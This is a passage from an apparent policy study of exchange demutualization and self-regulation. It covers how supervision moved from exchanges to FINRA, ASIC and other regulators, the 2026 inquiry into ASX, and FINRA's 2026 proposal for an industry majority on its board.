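New rules also create new cases. CME adopted its current rule against spoofing in 2014, long after it had converted, so its 204 spoofing notices have no direct equivalent from the years of member ownership. Cases of trading ahead of customers have nearly disappeared, with only three of the 846 notices citing CME's rule on the priority of customers' orders. Strict deterrence or poor detection could also explain this, but a more basic reason is that computers now match most orders, which leaves brokers far fewer chances to step in front of a customer than they had on a trading floor.

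Technology also changed what exchanges had to supervise. The average trade on the NYSE took two minutes in 1984 and 14 seconds in 2005, according to the SEC Historical Society, while its electronic rivals needed a second or less. Faster markets allow more misconduct that no human observer could notice, but they also leave records that a computer can search. The number of enforcement cases could therefore rise or fall regardless of who owned the exchange.

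The NYSE was already changing its enforcement staff before its ownership changed. Richard Ketchum, its chief regulatory officer, replaced the heads of the three main regulatory divisions and increased the budget and staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *For NYSE Unit, It’s Get Tough or Get Out*. He also wanted the unit, which had historically focused on individuals, to take part in major cases. A unit that makes this shift may bring fewer cases while punishing more serious misconduct.

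Supervision then moved to NYSE Regulation, a separate non-profit subsidiary, most of whose directors were independent of the exchange. It employed about 750 people in the mid-2000s, according to the SEC Historical Society. In 2007 much of its work passed to FINRA, and the cases that followed appeared in FINRA's figures. The NYSE's own case count would therefore have fallen steeply between 2004 and 2008 even if the same investigators had pursued the same number of brokers.

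A better study would measure misconduct separately from enforcement, as Christie and Schultz did with Nasdaq's public quotes. For trading ahead, researchers could search order records for customers who received worse prices than their brokers did at almost the same moment, and check how many of those trades the exchange investigated. They would need equally detailed records from before and after conversion, but the Consolidated Audit Trail covers only recent years, long after the NYSE and Nasdaq converted.

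## Moving supervision out of the exchange

In 2007 the NYSE stopped supervising its member firms, and FINRA took over the work. Many other exchanges have made similar changes since demutualizing, ranging from putting regulatory staff in a separate department or subsidiary to giving their work to a government agency. Usually only part of the work moves, and an exchange may still neglect the duties it keeps.

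### What regulators expected

In 2001, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of national securities regulators, published its *Issues Paper on Exchange Demutualization*. The paper explains that a for-profit exchange might spend too little on regulation because the cost appears in its accounts, while the benefit is hard to measure and the exchange may undervalue it. The paper also notes that such an exchange might instead enforce its rules more diligently because fines bring in revenue.

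IOSCO recommended no single remedy and pointed out that separation also has drawbacks. A contractor that earns most of its income from one exchange may not act independently of it. A government agency may lack the money or expertise to supervise. Either way, the exchange loses any advantage of running trading and supervision together.

In *Conflicts of interest in self-regulation*, written for the World Bank, Carson (2003) compared the views of exchanges and regulators in Asia, Europe and North America. Opinions varied widely, but Carson concluded that demutualization created new and greater conflicts of interest. Carson also observed that exchanges in many countries were already losing regulatory duties.

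Three years later, IOSCO's *Regulatory Issues Arising from Exchange Evolution* (2006) reported that none of the regulators it surveyed had blocked a conversion and that every exchange still did at least some of its traditional regulatory work. IOSCO advised against transferring duties lightly and wrote that most countries still valued exchanges as front-line regulators. Yet within four years the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia had all moved supervision further from their exchanges, in line with the trend Carson had described.

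Governments and regulators had started most of the transfers up to 2006, and the exchanges had not strongly opposed them. IOSCO suggested that an exchange might even want to give up a duty if the law forbids it to profit from the work or limits what it can charge, or if the work adds little to its reputation. An exchange's willingness to give up a duty is therefore poor evidence of how well it had performed that duty.

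The table lists the main cases, starting with those in which supervision moved least.

| Market | Who took over | What moved | What the exchange kept | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2017 | A subsidiary of the exchange | Front-line regulation of listings, members and trading | Ownership of the subsidiary | Concern about conflicts of interest |
| Japan, 2007 | A separate body in the Tokyo exchange's group | Listing reviews, market surveillance and inspection of members | A place in the same group as its regulator | The exchange's plan to list its shares |
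| Canada, 2002 | A company that the Toronto exchange partly owned | Market surveillance, under contract | Legal responsibility; listings | Competition from new trading systems |
| United States, 2007 | FINRA | Supervision of NYSE member firms | Surveillance of its own market; listings | Duplicate regulation of large brokers |
| Hong Kong, 2000 | The securities commission | Supervision of brokers' finances and controls | Trading rules; listings | Conversion and a merger |
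| Britain, 2000 | The financial regulator | Approval of companies for the official list | Trading rules; admission to its own market | Conversion and competition |
| Australia, 2010 | The securities commission | Supervision of trading | Listing and operating rules; clearing and settlement | Expected competition |

### An exchange's own shares

By October 2006, 19 exchanges or their parent companies had listed their shares, almost always on their own markets, which created a problem that mutual exchanges never had.

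A listed company must tell investors promptly about important news, and its exchange decides whether it has done so. Suppose an exchange listed on its own market expects a sharp fall in profit. If it delays the announcement, its own staff must decide whether their employer broke the rules and whether to suspend trading in its shares. A lenient decision would protect the share price and perhaps the managers' pay. Even if the staff cleared the exchange honestly, investors would have little reason to trust the result. An investigation into insider trading in the exchange's shares would raise the same problem, because the suspects might include the investigators' superiors.

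Most governments dealt with this by giving the decisions to someone else. In Australia, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore, the government regulator supervised the exchange's compliance with listing rules and the trading of its shares. The United States left more of the work with the exchanges. The NYSE's regulatory subsidiary had to confirm that the parent company met the listing standards and report on it every quarter, and an outside accounting firm checked the parent's compliance once a year.

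A 1998 Swedish law prohibited an exchange from listing its own shares but allowed it to list companies that owned it. OM, the parent of the Stockholm exchange, was listed there, so the exchange still had to supervise a company whose share price mattered to the exchange's own managers. In 2001, the law professor Caroline Bradley concluded that no perfect arrangement existed for trading in an exchange's own shares.

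### Rivals on the list

An exchange can face a similar conflict over other companies' shares. The Australian Stock Exchange (ASX) listed its own shares in October 1998, and the law made the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) the listing authority for those shares, but not for the shares of ASX's rivals. That December, ASX announced a bid for the Sydney Futures Exchange. In May 1999 Computershare, a share-registry and technology company listed on ASX, made a competing bid.

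ASX now had to supervise the disclosures of Computershare, a company it was bidding against. Even the news of the rival bid had to go out through ASX's announcement system. Jillian Segal, then ASIC's deputy chair, told other regulators in a speech, *Market Demutualisation and Privatisation* (2001), that ASIC had persuaded both companies to sign a contract. Until the contest ended, ASX could not make any substantive decision about Computershare without consulting ASIC and following its advice.

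Neither bid succeeded, but the overlap grew when ASX bought half of a joint venture that competed with Computershare for registry business, and 15 percent of a listed company that routed orders and sold market information. Segal concluded that such conflicts arise without warning and that regulators have to settle them almost immediately. Australia's next financial services law required market operators to have arrangements for handling every conflict between their commercial interests and their duties.

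Other jurisdictions set up standing procedures. In Canada, a conflicts committee had to notify the regulator of any listing matter involving a competitor of the Toronto exchange. In Hong Kong, a listed company that suspected a conflict could take the facts directly to the regulator. Such procedures help with decisions that a company knows about, but they do less to stop information from leaking within the exchange, whose listing staff may learn a competitor's plans before the public does. IOSCO therefore wanted exchanges to keep confidential listing information away from their commercial staff.

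### Separate departments and subsidiaries

Many exchanges responded to the conflicts by separating their regulatory staff from the people who sell their services. The Montreal exchange created a regulatory division that reported to an independent board committee, and the exchange could not spend fines on its commercial activities. The NYSE did much the same with its non-profit subsidiary, NYSE Regulation.

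ASX started with a weaker reform in 2000, when it announced a subsidiary, ASX Supervisory Review, to check the work of the exchange's supervisors without replacing them. Most of the subsidiary's five directors had to be independent of ASX, and ASIC could object to a director's removal. The subsidiary could say publicly whether ASX was spending enough on supervision, but it depended on ASX for all its money and staff. In 2006 ASX went further and announced that a new subsidiary, with its own board and a chief supervision officer, would take over the supervision.

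Singapore took longer to move supervision out of its exchange. When its stock and futures exchanges converted and merged in 1999, the new company, SGX, kept all their regulatory functions. The Monetary Authority of Singapore took charge of supervising SGX's own compliance with the listing rules and, in 2003, of inspecting brokers on site. SGX did not move its remaining regulatory work into a separate subsidiary, Singapore Exchange Regulation, until 2017. The subsidiary has its own board, and most of the members are independent of SGX. SGX had been listed for almost 17 years by then, so its conversion cannot have been the immediate cause of the separation.

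In Japan, the Tokyo Stock Exchange moved regulation into a separate legal body before it sold shares to the public. It was already a company when a 2006 law allowed exchanges to delegate regulation in this way, and it set up the body in 2007 as it prepared to list. The body, now called Japan Exchange Regulation, reviews companies that apply to list, inspects brokers and monitors trading. Its parent group listed in 2013, after Tokyo merged with the Osaka exchange.

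A separate board makes it harder for a sales manager to stop an investigation. But it does not give the investigators their own income, and the parent company still benefits from spending less on them. Separation within a corporate group therefore protects better against interference in particular cases than against general underfunding.

### Contracts with an outside regulator

Under a regulatory services agreement, an exchange pays another body to do its surveillance or enforcement but keeps the legal responsibility. If the contractor fails to detect market manipulation, the supervisor can still hold the exchange responsible, so the exchange has to check the contractor's work.

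Canada's first contract came after rules that let new trading systems compete with the exchanges. The Toronto exchange had put its market regulation staff into a separate division when it converted in 2000. Two years later, a new company, Market Regulation Services, took over that work. The exchange owned it jointly with the Investment Dealers Association, the self-regulator for brokers. The company monitored trading on the exchanges and their new competitors under a single set of rules. The Toronto exchange continued to decide which companies could list.

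This arrangement addressed two of the problems that competition creates. One body could follow a trader across venues, and each venue paid toward surveillance that benefited them all. But Toronto still owned part of the company that supervised its competitors. That ended in 2008, when Market Regulation Services merged with the Investment Dealers Association to form the Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada, an industry regulator that no exchange owned. Eight years earlier, a department of the exchange had handled surveillance of Toronto's market. In 2023 the new regulator merged with the self-regulator for mutual fund dealers to form what is now the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO). That merger had little to do with exchanges and mainly spared firms that sold both securities and funds from answering to two regulators.

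In the United States, several exchanges hired the NASD in the same way. The NASD was a convenient choice because it was leaving the exchange business. After the Nasdaq scandal of the 1990s, it had put its market and its regulatory staff into separate subsidiaries. In April 2000 its members voted to sell most of Nasdaq, which would leave it with a stake of about 22 percent, according to Karmel (2000), in *Demutualization*. By the end of 2006 the NASD had sold all its shares and no longer owned an exchange.

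### How FINRA was formed

The largest American brokers had long answered to two self-regulators. Almost every firm that dealt with the public had to belong to the NASD, and those that traded on the NYSE were also members there. Fewer than 200 firms belonged to both. They had to follow two rulebooks, which sometimes treated the same conduct differently, and prepare for two sets of examiners.

The industry had been considering alternatives to its system of supervision since the NYSE and the NASD first announced plans to demutualize their markets. Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 3* (2002) reports that the brokers' trade association set up a committee to compare the existing system with other models. The NYSE's demutualization in 2006 made it easier to merge the regulators, because brokers no longer owned the exchange and had less reason to want it to supervise them.

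In November 2006, the same month that IOSCO published its second paper, the NASD and the NYSE announced that they would combine their supervision of brokerage firms. NASD members approved the necessary by-law changes in January 2007, the SEC approved them in July, and FINRA began work on July 30. About 470 employees of NYSE Regulation moved to the new body, along with responsibility for examining member firms, checking their finances and dealings with customers, handling the related disciplinary cases, and arbitrating disputes.

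After the merger, NYSE Regulation continued to monitor trading on the exchange and enforce the listing rules, so the NYSE was still in charge of the two areas closest to its revenue. FINRA's creation therefore removed less of the conflict than its name suggests. FINRA became responsible for checking whether brokers had enough capital and whether they had sold customers unsuitable investments, matters that had little to do with where the brokers traded.

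### Surveillance leaves the NYSE and partly returns

In June 2010, the NYSE also hired FINRA to do its market surveillance under a regulatory services agreement. More than 200 employees moved to FINRA. NYSE Regulation kept the listing rules and remained legally responsible for the work FINRA took over. With data from both the NYSE and Nasdaq, FINRA could monitor markets that handled roughly 80 percent of US share trading.

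The arrangement lasted less than six years. Intercontinental Exchange, a listed company that runs futures markets, bought the NYSE's parent in 2013. The following year the NYSE announced that it would not renew the contract in its existing form, and in January 2016 it resumed surveillance, investigation and enforcement for misconduct that took place only on its own markets. Under a new contract, FINRA continued to look for misconduct that spanned several venues.

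This division fits the free-rider problem, because the NYSE gets much of the benefit of policing its own market but little of the benefit of catching manipulators who use several venues. The contract was also easier to reverse than the 2007 merger. The NYSE could take back market surveillance when the agreement ended because the duty had always belonged to it. It could not have reclaimed broker supervision as easily, since the firms now belonged to FINRA and followed its rules. An exchange that can end a contract also has some influence over a regulator that wants to keep the income. IOSCO raised this concern in 2001, although FINRA had many other sources of revenue.

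### Hong Kong's division of duties

Hong Kong moved some supervision to a state regulator but left the exchange much of its old role. In March 2000 its stock and futures exchanges demutualized and merged into a single company, now called HKEX, which listed its shares that June. The state regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission, took over the supervision of brokers' capital and internal controls. HKEX continued to enforce its trading rules and to manage the risk that a broker would default on its trades.

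HKEX also kept the front-line job of admitting companies to its market, which is where the pressure to earn listing fees is strongest. The government tried to contain this conflict of interest by other means. The law requires HKEX to put the public interest ahead of its other interests, and officials appointed about half of its first board. The commission supervises HKEX as a listed company and approves the fees HKEX charges where it has a monopoly. Under rules adopted in 2003, the commission can also object to a new listing.

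Conversion and the merger prompted these changes, but they do not explain why supervision of brokers' finances moved out of the exchange while supervision of listings stayed. A government worried only about profit-seeking might have moved listings and left brokers' finances, because an exchange earns fees from new listings, which gives it a reason to be lax, but bears part of the loss when a broker fails, which gives it a reason to be careful.

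### London's listing authority

Britain did take the listing role away from its exchange. The London Stock Exchange had been the country's official listing authority, so it applied a public law as well as its own rules. After the exchange announced its conversion in July 1999, the Treasury agreed that this role should pass to the Financial Services Authority, then the state's financial regulator. The transfer took place on May 1, 2000, according to IOSCO's 2001 paper. The 2006 paper gives the year as 2001, but IOSCO's date is more reliable because it includes the exact day and was published only a year after the transfer.

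The two papers also give different reasons for the move. The first says that the Treasury was responding to the exchange's new commercial approach, and the second says that the government wanted to remove the exchange's advantage over emerging competitors. These reasons are compatible, since if the London exchange had kept the role, a company that wanted its shares traded on a competing British exchange might first have needed London's approval.

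Britain had moved the duty most like a government function out of the exchange. The exchange still decided which shares could trade on its own market, so a company now needed two approvals instead of one. It also still supervised its customers day to day, monitoring trading and carrying out preliminary investigations of insider dealing and market abuse.

### Australia takes over trading supervision

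Australia made the opposite choice. In August 2009 the government announced that ASIC would supervise trading on all the country's licensed markets, and the transfer took effect on August 1, 2010. ASIC began monitoring trading in real time and enforcing new market integrity rules against brokers. ASX kept its listing rules, its own operating rules for brokers, and its clearing and settlement businesses, which guarantee trades and exchange the shares for money.

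The immediate reason was competition from Chi-X, a new trading venue that wanted to open in Australia. ASX would have been supervising brokers who could take their orders to its competitor, and it would have seen only part of their trading. Chi-X opened in October 2011. Now called Cboe Australia, it handled 18.5 percent of trading in shares and similar products in the last quarter of 2025.

ASX went through almost every form of separation in twelve years. Its conversion started the process, but it took a competitor's arrival to complete it.

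### What remained at ASX

ASX kept its role in running the market after the 2010 change. Its main competitor, Cboe Australia, still relies on it to clear and settle trades. Several breakdowns have since drawn attention to how ASX performs these duties. A failed software upgrade closed its share market for a full day in November 2020. In 2022 it abandoned a five-year attempt to replace CHESS, the system that settles share trades, and in December 2024 CHESS failed to complete a day's settlements on time.

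In June 2025 ASIC appointed three outside experts to investigate ASX, a step that its *Market licensees and clearing and settlement facility licensees assessment report* (2026) describes as unprecedented. The experts' final report, *Inquiry into ASX Group* (Whitfield, Holman and Debelle, 2026), concludes that ASX had weakened critical systems in order to pay high returns to shareholders. This is close to what the regulators of 2001 had feared, although ASX mostly neglected technology and staff rather than disciplinary cases.

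The experts compared ASX with seven exchange groups from other countries over 16 financial years. ASX's operating costs were 23 to 38 percent of its revenue, while the other groups averaged 40 to 46 percent. In the five years to mid-2025, ASX paid out 95 percent of its reported profits as dividends. These ratios do not prove underinvestment by themselves, because a company with little competition can charge high prices, which raises its revenue and makes the same spending a smaller share of it.

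ASX's internal records are stronger evidence. In November 2022 its staff assessed 46 critical systems and rated almost 40 percent of them riskier than the board would accept. They reported that funding was not keeping pace with the age of the systems. An internal audit in 2024 also found that a lack of funding was a main cause of outdated technology. ASX has since increased its investment, and it may not have had more outages than its foreign counterparts.

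An error in August 2025 showed how the weaknesses could affect a regulatory task. ASX checks about 150,000 company announcements a year, and a small team does much of the work by hand. Infomedia, a listed software company, announced that the private equity firm TPG Capital Asia had agreed to buy it. ASX staff also published the news under the name of TPG Telecom, an unrelated company. They noticed within eight minutes, but their correction did not say that the announcement did not concern TPG Telecom. ASX let TPG Telecom's shares open for trading, and the price fell. ASX then halted trading in the shares and cancelled 1,491 trades worth about A$3.3 million.

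ASX told ASIC that the cause was human error. Whitfield and colleagues instead attribute it to poor controls and a lack of investment in automated tools. Several people they interviewed also doubted whether the teams that enforce the listing and operating rules had enough staff, expertise or suitable systems. Whitfield and colleagues did not measure how many breaches these teams missed, so this part of their report shows that there was concern about enforcement but does not show that enforcement was lax.

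Shareholder ownership cannot be the whole explanation, because six of the seven foreign groups are also listed companies and on average they spent a larger share of revenue than ASX. The experts note that ASX faces little competition in most of its businesses and, unlike some Asian exchanges, has no large government shareholder. ASX therefore had fewer outside limits on how it balanced dividends against maintenance.

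The remedy was to separate clearing and settlement from the rest of ASX internally. The experts thought that making ASX give up these businesses, as some people wanted, would be too disruptive while so much else needed repair. In February 2026 the chief executive and two other directors of the parent company left the boards of the clearing and settlement subsidiaries, which will also get their own managing director. ASIC (2025) announced that ASX must hold an additional A$150 million in capital until the repairs are complete. AAP's *ASX vows reform after placing investors over markets* reports that ASX's chairman, David Clarke, accepted that the company had a "defensive and insular" culture.

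### Whether separation improved enforcement

There is little evidence that any of these moves improved enforcement. IOSCO's papers describe the arrangements but do not measure how much misconduct each exchange caught before and after adopting one. Its 2006 paper reports that 15 self-regulatory bodies, most of them exchanges, saw little danger in for-profit ownership, and that several thought conflicts were worse at mutual exchanges. These bodies had an obvious interest in keeping their powers. Carson also collected opinions and regulatory responses.

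The national examples are weak evidence about the effect of moving supervision, because other things changed around the same time. In Australia, ASIC gained new rules when it took over supervision, and a second trading venue opened 15 months later. FINRA began work just before the 2008 financial crisis, which exposed misconduct that had gone unnoticed in better years. The NYSE had also replaced its senior regulatory staff before FINRA existed. A rise in enforcement cases after any of these transfers could have come from the new regulator, the new rules or the state of the market.

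The NYSE's surveillance offers a better test, because it moved out of the exchange in 2010 and partly returned in 2016. For misconduct confined to the NYSE, researchers could compare the share of suspicious trades that led to an investigation in the years just before and after each move. If the exchange's commercial interests weaken enforcement, that share should have risen after 2010 and fallen after 2016. The comparison would need to account for better technology and the exchange's change of owner between the two moves.

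Theory is also inconclusive. In Reiffen and Robe's model, a for-profit exchange inspects brokers often because it can charge customers more for honest trading. Because a separate regulator does not collect those trading fees, it has less reason to protect a valuable customer of the exchange, but it also lacks the exchange's financial reason to catch a dishonest broker. Separation could therefore reduce enforcement of trade practice rules unless something else motivates the regulator. The case for a shared regulator is much stronger for manipulation across several venues, where an exchange has little to gain from its own efforts.

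An exchange can also lose expertise when it transfers supervision, as the Chicago Board Options Exchange did when it moved its short-selling surveillance to another department in 2008. FINRA reduced this risk in 2007 and 2010 by hiring the NYSE's investigators when it took over their work. That made the change less disruptive, but it also left many of the same people supervising the same firms.

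## Who pays for and who governs the separate regulator

FINRA has no shareholders and owns no stock exchange, but the brokerage firms it supervises provide most of its money and elect part of its board. In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives outnumber public ones on that board, which would undo a safeguard the SEC demanded after the Nasdaq scandal.

### Fees, contracts and fines

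FINRA charges member firms fees based mainly on their revenue, their trading volume and the number of registered securities staff they employ. It also earns money by registering and testing brokers and by doing surveillance for exchanges.

Exchanges can end their contracts with FINRA, as the NYSE partly did in 2016, but brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, so they cannot threaten to take their fees elsewhere. FINRA is therefore less vulnerable than an exchange whose largest brokers can send their orders to a competitor. But firms that dislike how FINRA treats them have more reason to seek influence over its board, or to complain to the SEC and Congress.

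Fines are a smaller and less predictable source of money. In 2021 FINRA fined the brokerage Robinhood $57 million, then its largest fine, and it cannot count on a case of that size every year. A regulator that paid its staff out of fines would also have a reason to punish firms for minor or doubtful breaches. FINRA therefore accounts for fines separately from its operating budget, restricts their use and publishes a yearly report on how it spends them (FINRA, 2026). At its first meeting each year, its board allocates the previous year's fines to capital projects (FINRA, 2025).

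These limits weaken the incentive to impose fines but do not remove it. Suppose FINRA needs $50 million for a new computer system. If last year's fines cover the cost, it does not have to raise the money from members. Firms that paid no fines benefit, and FINRA can afford projects that its members might have refused to fund.

### Who sits on the board

FINRA's board has 22 to 25 members, according to its *Election Notice* (2026). One is the chief executive, 10 are industry governors and the remaining 11 to 14 are public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm.

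Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Three represent large firms (at least 500 registered people), one represents mid-size firms, and three represent small firms (no more than 150). In April 2026 FINRA had 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, so each large-firm governor represented 52 firms and each small-firm governor 949. The board appoints the other three industry governors and all the public governors from candidates its nominating committee recommends.

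FINRA's industry governors have included people from J.P. Morgan Chase, Merrill and Robinhood, as well as from much smaller firms. Scott Curtis, the board's chair since 2025, is also an industry governor and the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James, so the board's public majority does not prevent an executive of a regulated firm from leading it. The board reelected him in July (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*).

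Public governors can also come from within finance. Heather Traeger, for example, is general counsel of a Texas pension fund for teachers. According to FINRA, she previously worked at the SEC and as a partner in a law firm, and chaired the council that hears appeals in FINRA's disciplinary cases. This career provides knowledge of securities law and experience with a large investor, but it differs from representing individuals who have lost money to a broker.

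The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, has long argued that the public seats do not protect the public. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* examined an earlier board with 13 public and 10 industry governors and concluded that the industry still had substantial control. In InvestmentNews' *PIABA accuses Finra of conflicts of interest*, one of the association's lawyers called the board a "de facto industry board." PIABA said that many public governors had long careers in the securities industry and that the board seldom included people known mainly as investor advocates. It proposed several such advocates as replacements.

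### The November 2026 proposal

FINRA filed its proposal on November 2, and the SEC published notice of it on November 10. The board would shrink to 13 to 20 members, including the chief executive, and industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The table compares the smallest and largest boards under each arrangement.

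| Board | Total seats | Industry governors | Public governors | Chief executive | Public share, excluding chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, smallest | 22 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 52% |
| Current, largest | 25 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 58% |
| Proposed, smallest | 13 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 42% |
| Proposed, largest | 20 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 47% |

The industry would gain its advantage without adding seats. Even the largest new board would have 10 industry governors, the same number as today, but at least two fewer public governors.

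How much power the industry gained would depend on the chief executive's vote. On a board of 20, the 10 industry governors would have half the votes, so the public governors and the chief executive together could block them. On a board of 13, the seven industry governors could outvote everyone else. Across the proposed range, industry governors would have half the votes on every even-numbered board and a majority on every odd-numbered one.

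Industry governors could also hold a majority on the executive, finance, nominations and regulatory policy committees. The nominations committee matters most in the long run because it recommends candidates for the public seats. If industry representatives controlled both that committee and the board, they would choose the public governors who were supposed to check them. Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six.

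FINRA expects a smaller board to work more efficiently, make better use of industry expertise and include firms of more sizes and business models. But the current rules already reserve seats for different kinds of firms, and a smaller board has fewer seats to divide among them. The need for expertise also doesn't by itself justify giving industry most of the votes, since the board could consult industry experts without doing so.

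### What the sale of Nasdaq changed

FINRA mainly argues that the conditions behind the 1996 settlement no longer exist, because the sale of Nasdaq removed the market-related conflicts that had led to the public majority.

The sale of Nasdaq removed one conflict of interest, because strict supervision can no longer drive companies or traders away from a market FINRA owns. But the dealers on the NASD's committees profited from wide spreads, and they would have had the same reason to block an investigation if someone else had owned Nasdaq. Brokers on FINRA's board still have an interest in its rules and budget, because it supervises their employers.

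FINRA's other safeguards address that conflict more directly. Its professional staff, rather than a committee of members, decide whether to bring a case. The audit committee would keep its public majority and public chair, internal audit staff would continue to check FINRA's work, and the SEC would still oversee the organization.

According to Bureaucracy Times, FINRA also says its adjudication is independent and does not involve members. Yet in February 2025 it welcomed people from two member firms, Cambridge Investment Research and Heim, Young & Associates, to the National Adjudicatory Council, which hears disciplinary appeals. Industry representatives may be useful judges of what is normal in their business, but their presence means that members are involved in part of the process.

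The safeguards also protect individual cases better than they protect the enforcement program as a whole. A governor who cannot stop staff from investigating a particular firm can still vote for a weaker rule, a chief executive who gives enforcement low priority, or a smaller budget that could reduce the number of investigators.

The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists a December 4 comment deadline for the proposal and, as of late November, no decision. The SEC generally has up to 240 days to decide after a proposal appears in the Federal Register, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Policy Agenda* (2026), so its decision may not come until July 2027. FINRA is separately applying for relief from the 1996 undertaking on the make-up of its board and committees, but it is not asking to end the undertaking that protects its audit committee.

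### The Stanford and Madoff failures

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff admitted running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that uses new investors' money to pay earlier investors their supposed returns. Two months later the SEC accused Allen Stanford of a multibillion-dollar fraud involving certificates of deposit from a bank he owned in Antigua. Both men owned US brokerage firms that FINRA supervised. FINRA's board appointed a special committee, led by former comptroller general Charles Bowsher, to find out what its examiners had missed.

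The committee's 2009 report found that the NASD had received warnings about Stanford's certificates from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, including a former employee who had brought a claim in the NASD's own arbitration system. Staff doubted that certificates from a foreign bank counted as securities under US law, and this uncertainty about their authority held back the investigation. But the NASD had a strong reason to investigate, because a member firm was selling the certificates to its customers.

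Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to supervise. The committee still concluded that examiners of his brokerage had come across facts they should have pursued. Madoff was a former chairman of Nasdaq, but that is not evidence that the examiners favored him.

These failures are weak evidence that members had captured the regulator, because doubts about legal authority and poor use of warnings can explain much of what happened without any pressure from the board. The failures also show the limits of public board seats. The NASD had already adopted the public representation that the SEC required in 1996, but public governors cannot act on warnings that staff never bring to them.

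FINRA responded by creating an office to detect fraud, and its leaders argued for authority over investment advisers. That authority would have closed the gap that Madoff used, but it would also have given FINRA more firms to supervise and collect fees from.

### FINRA Forward and the enforcement review

The governance proposal followed a wider program called FINRA Forward, which began in April 2025. The program's stated aims include updating rules, giving member firms more support in following them, and expanding work against fraud and cyberattacks (FINRA, 2026). In June 2026 the board approved four rule proposals that grew out of the program, and FINRA (2026) praised greater flexibility for remote inspections when it announced them.

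Some of FINRA's recent proposals help firms, while others protect their customers. In December 2025 the board supported letting collective trust funds, which pool money from retirement plans, buy shares in initial public offerings under FINRA's rules. At the same meeting, it also backed a proposal to let firms briefly delay transactions when they suspect that someone is defrauding a customer (FINRA, 2025). These changes do not establish that FINRA is giving in to its members, since some rules do become outdated.

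An outside review of enforcement could have a more direct effect on how FINRA treats misconduct. FINRA appears open to the review's recommendations, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*. Experts told Law360 that firms could get more information about cases, more chances to defend themselves early and easier ways to earn credit for cooperating. Global Relay's *FINRA Rule 2010* lists recommendations, apparently from the same review, including new enforcement principles, changes to due process, closer involvement by the chief executive and more contact with member firms.

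Firms can fairly expect to know what FINRA accuses them of and to answer before it decides on a penalty. Early discussion could also help investigators drop weak cases and concentrate on strong ones. But it would create more opportunities to negotiate, which well-funded firms may be able to use more effectively than individual brokers or small firms.

The chief executive's role matters to the board proposal because FINRA defends an industry majority partly on the ground that its staff control enforcement. If the chief executive became more involved in enforcement and answered to a board with an industry majority, members would have a new, indirect way to influence enforcement. The effect would depend on whether the chief executive set general priorities or took part in decisions about particular firms.

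### Capture or overreach

Critics of FINRA disagree about whom it serves. PIABA thinks it protects brokers at investors' expense, and cites unpaid arbitration awards as evidence. In 2024, brokers left unpaid 37 cents of every dollar that FINRA's arbitrators awarded to investors, and about $80 million in awards went uncollected between 2020 and 2024, according to PIABA (2026). The association links the unpaid awards to FINRA's board, which it describes as "stacked with securities industry members".

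The unpaid awards are a loss to investors, but their link to the board is less certain. Public governors outnumbered industry governors throughout those years. A broker may also fail to pay because the firm has closed or has no money. In that case, a stricter board could protect future customers by requiring firms to hold more capital or insurance, but it could not easily collect the old debts. If PIABA is right that many public governors share the industry's outlook, their majority has been a weak safeguard, and losing it might change less than one would expect from counting seats.

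PIABA also opposes changes to arbitration that FINRA proposed in 2026. In a May statement, PIABA (2026) warned that the changes would allow more dismissals before a hearing and reduce the pool of arbitrators. PIABA's lawyers have a professional interest in keeping arbitration open to claims, just as brokers have an interest in limiting them.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, thinks FINRA has too much freedom. In a comment on a 2014 plan to collect customer account data from brokers every month, it complained that FINRA set its own agenda, salaries and budget and was not truly accountable to the public, the industry or the government. It also argued that the data plan looked like an attempt to micromanage firms. On this view, more industry governors would give firms a say in an organization they have to pay for and cannot leave.

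FINRA shelved the data plan the following year after widespread objections, including from brokers. The industry could therefore help stop a costly proposal without a majority on the board. But the plan also raised serious privacy concerns, so its withdrawal does not prove that FINRA put brokers' interests first.

Members cannot leave FINRA, which is a reason to give them some influence but not necessarily most of the votes. Investors cannot choose a different regulator for their broker either, and they elect no governors. If members controlled FINRA, it could therefore become lax for the same reason as a mutual exchange in Reiffen and Robe's model whose customers have poor alternatives.

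The two criticisms can also apply to different members. A small firm may find FINRA's rules and examinations overbearing because it has few staff to deal with them, while a large firm can afford lawyers and gets much more of a governor's attention. An industry majority would not necessarily help the small firm. Large and small firms each elect three governors, so if they disagreed about a rule or a fee, the governors the board appoints could decide the outcome.

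FINRA made its proposal while public governors still held most of the seats. They may have accepted its reasons or been too close to the industry to resist, and their votes alone could not show which. A record of how often public governors opposed industry governors on budgets, rules and senior appointments, and which side won, would be better evidence of whether their majority had been an effective check.

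## The government agency behind the self-regulator

The SEC can overrule FINRA's decisions, whoever controls FINRA's board. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, hoped the agency would rarely have to use such powers. He wanted the exchanges to lead and the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, an article for the Cato Institute, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) recalls this image and argues that the SEC has been "standing in the room" since Congress expanded its powers in 1975.

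### How a threat can make a self-regulator stricter

DeMarzo and colleagues formalized Douglas's idea in an economic model. They found that an SRO acting for its members inspects them too rarely, but that it will inspect more if a government agency can also inspect them, even when the agency's inspections cost more than the SRO's.

In their model, the SRO sets its inspection rate first. The agency sees that rate and decides whether to add inspections of its own. The agency acts for customers, who pay for all the inspections. If the SRO inspects less than the agency would as the only inspector, the agency makes up the difference. Lax inspection by the SRO therefore doesn't reduce the scrutiny its members face, but it makes that scrutiny more expensive, which drives customers away. The SRO does better by carrying out all the inspections itself.

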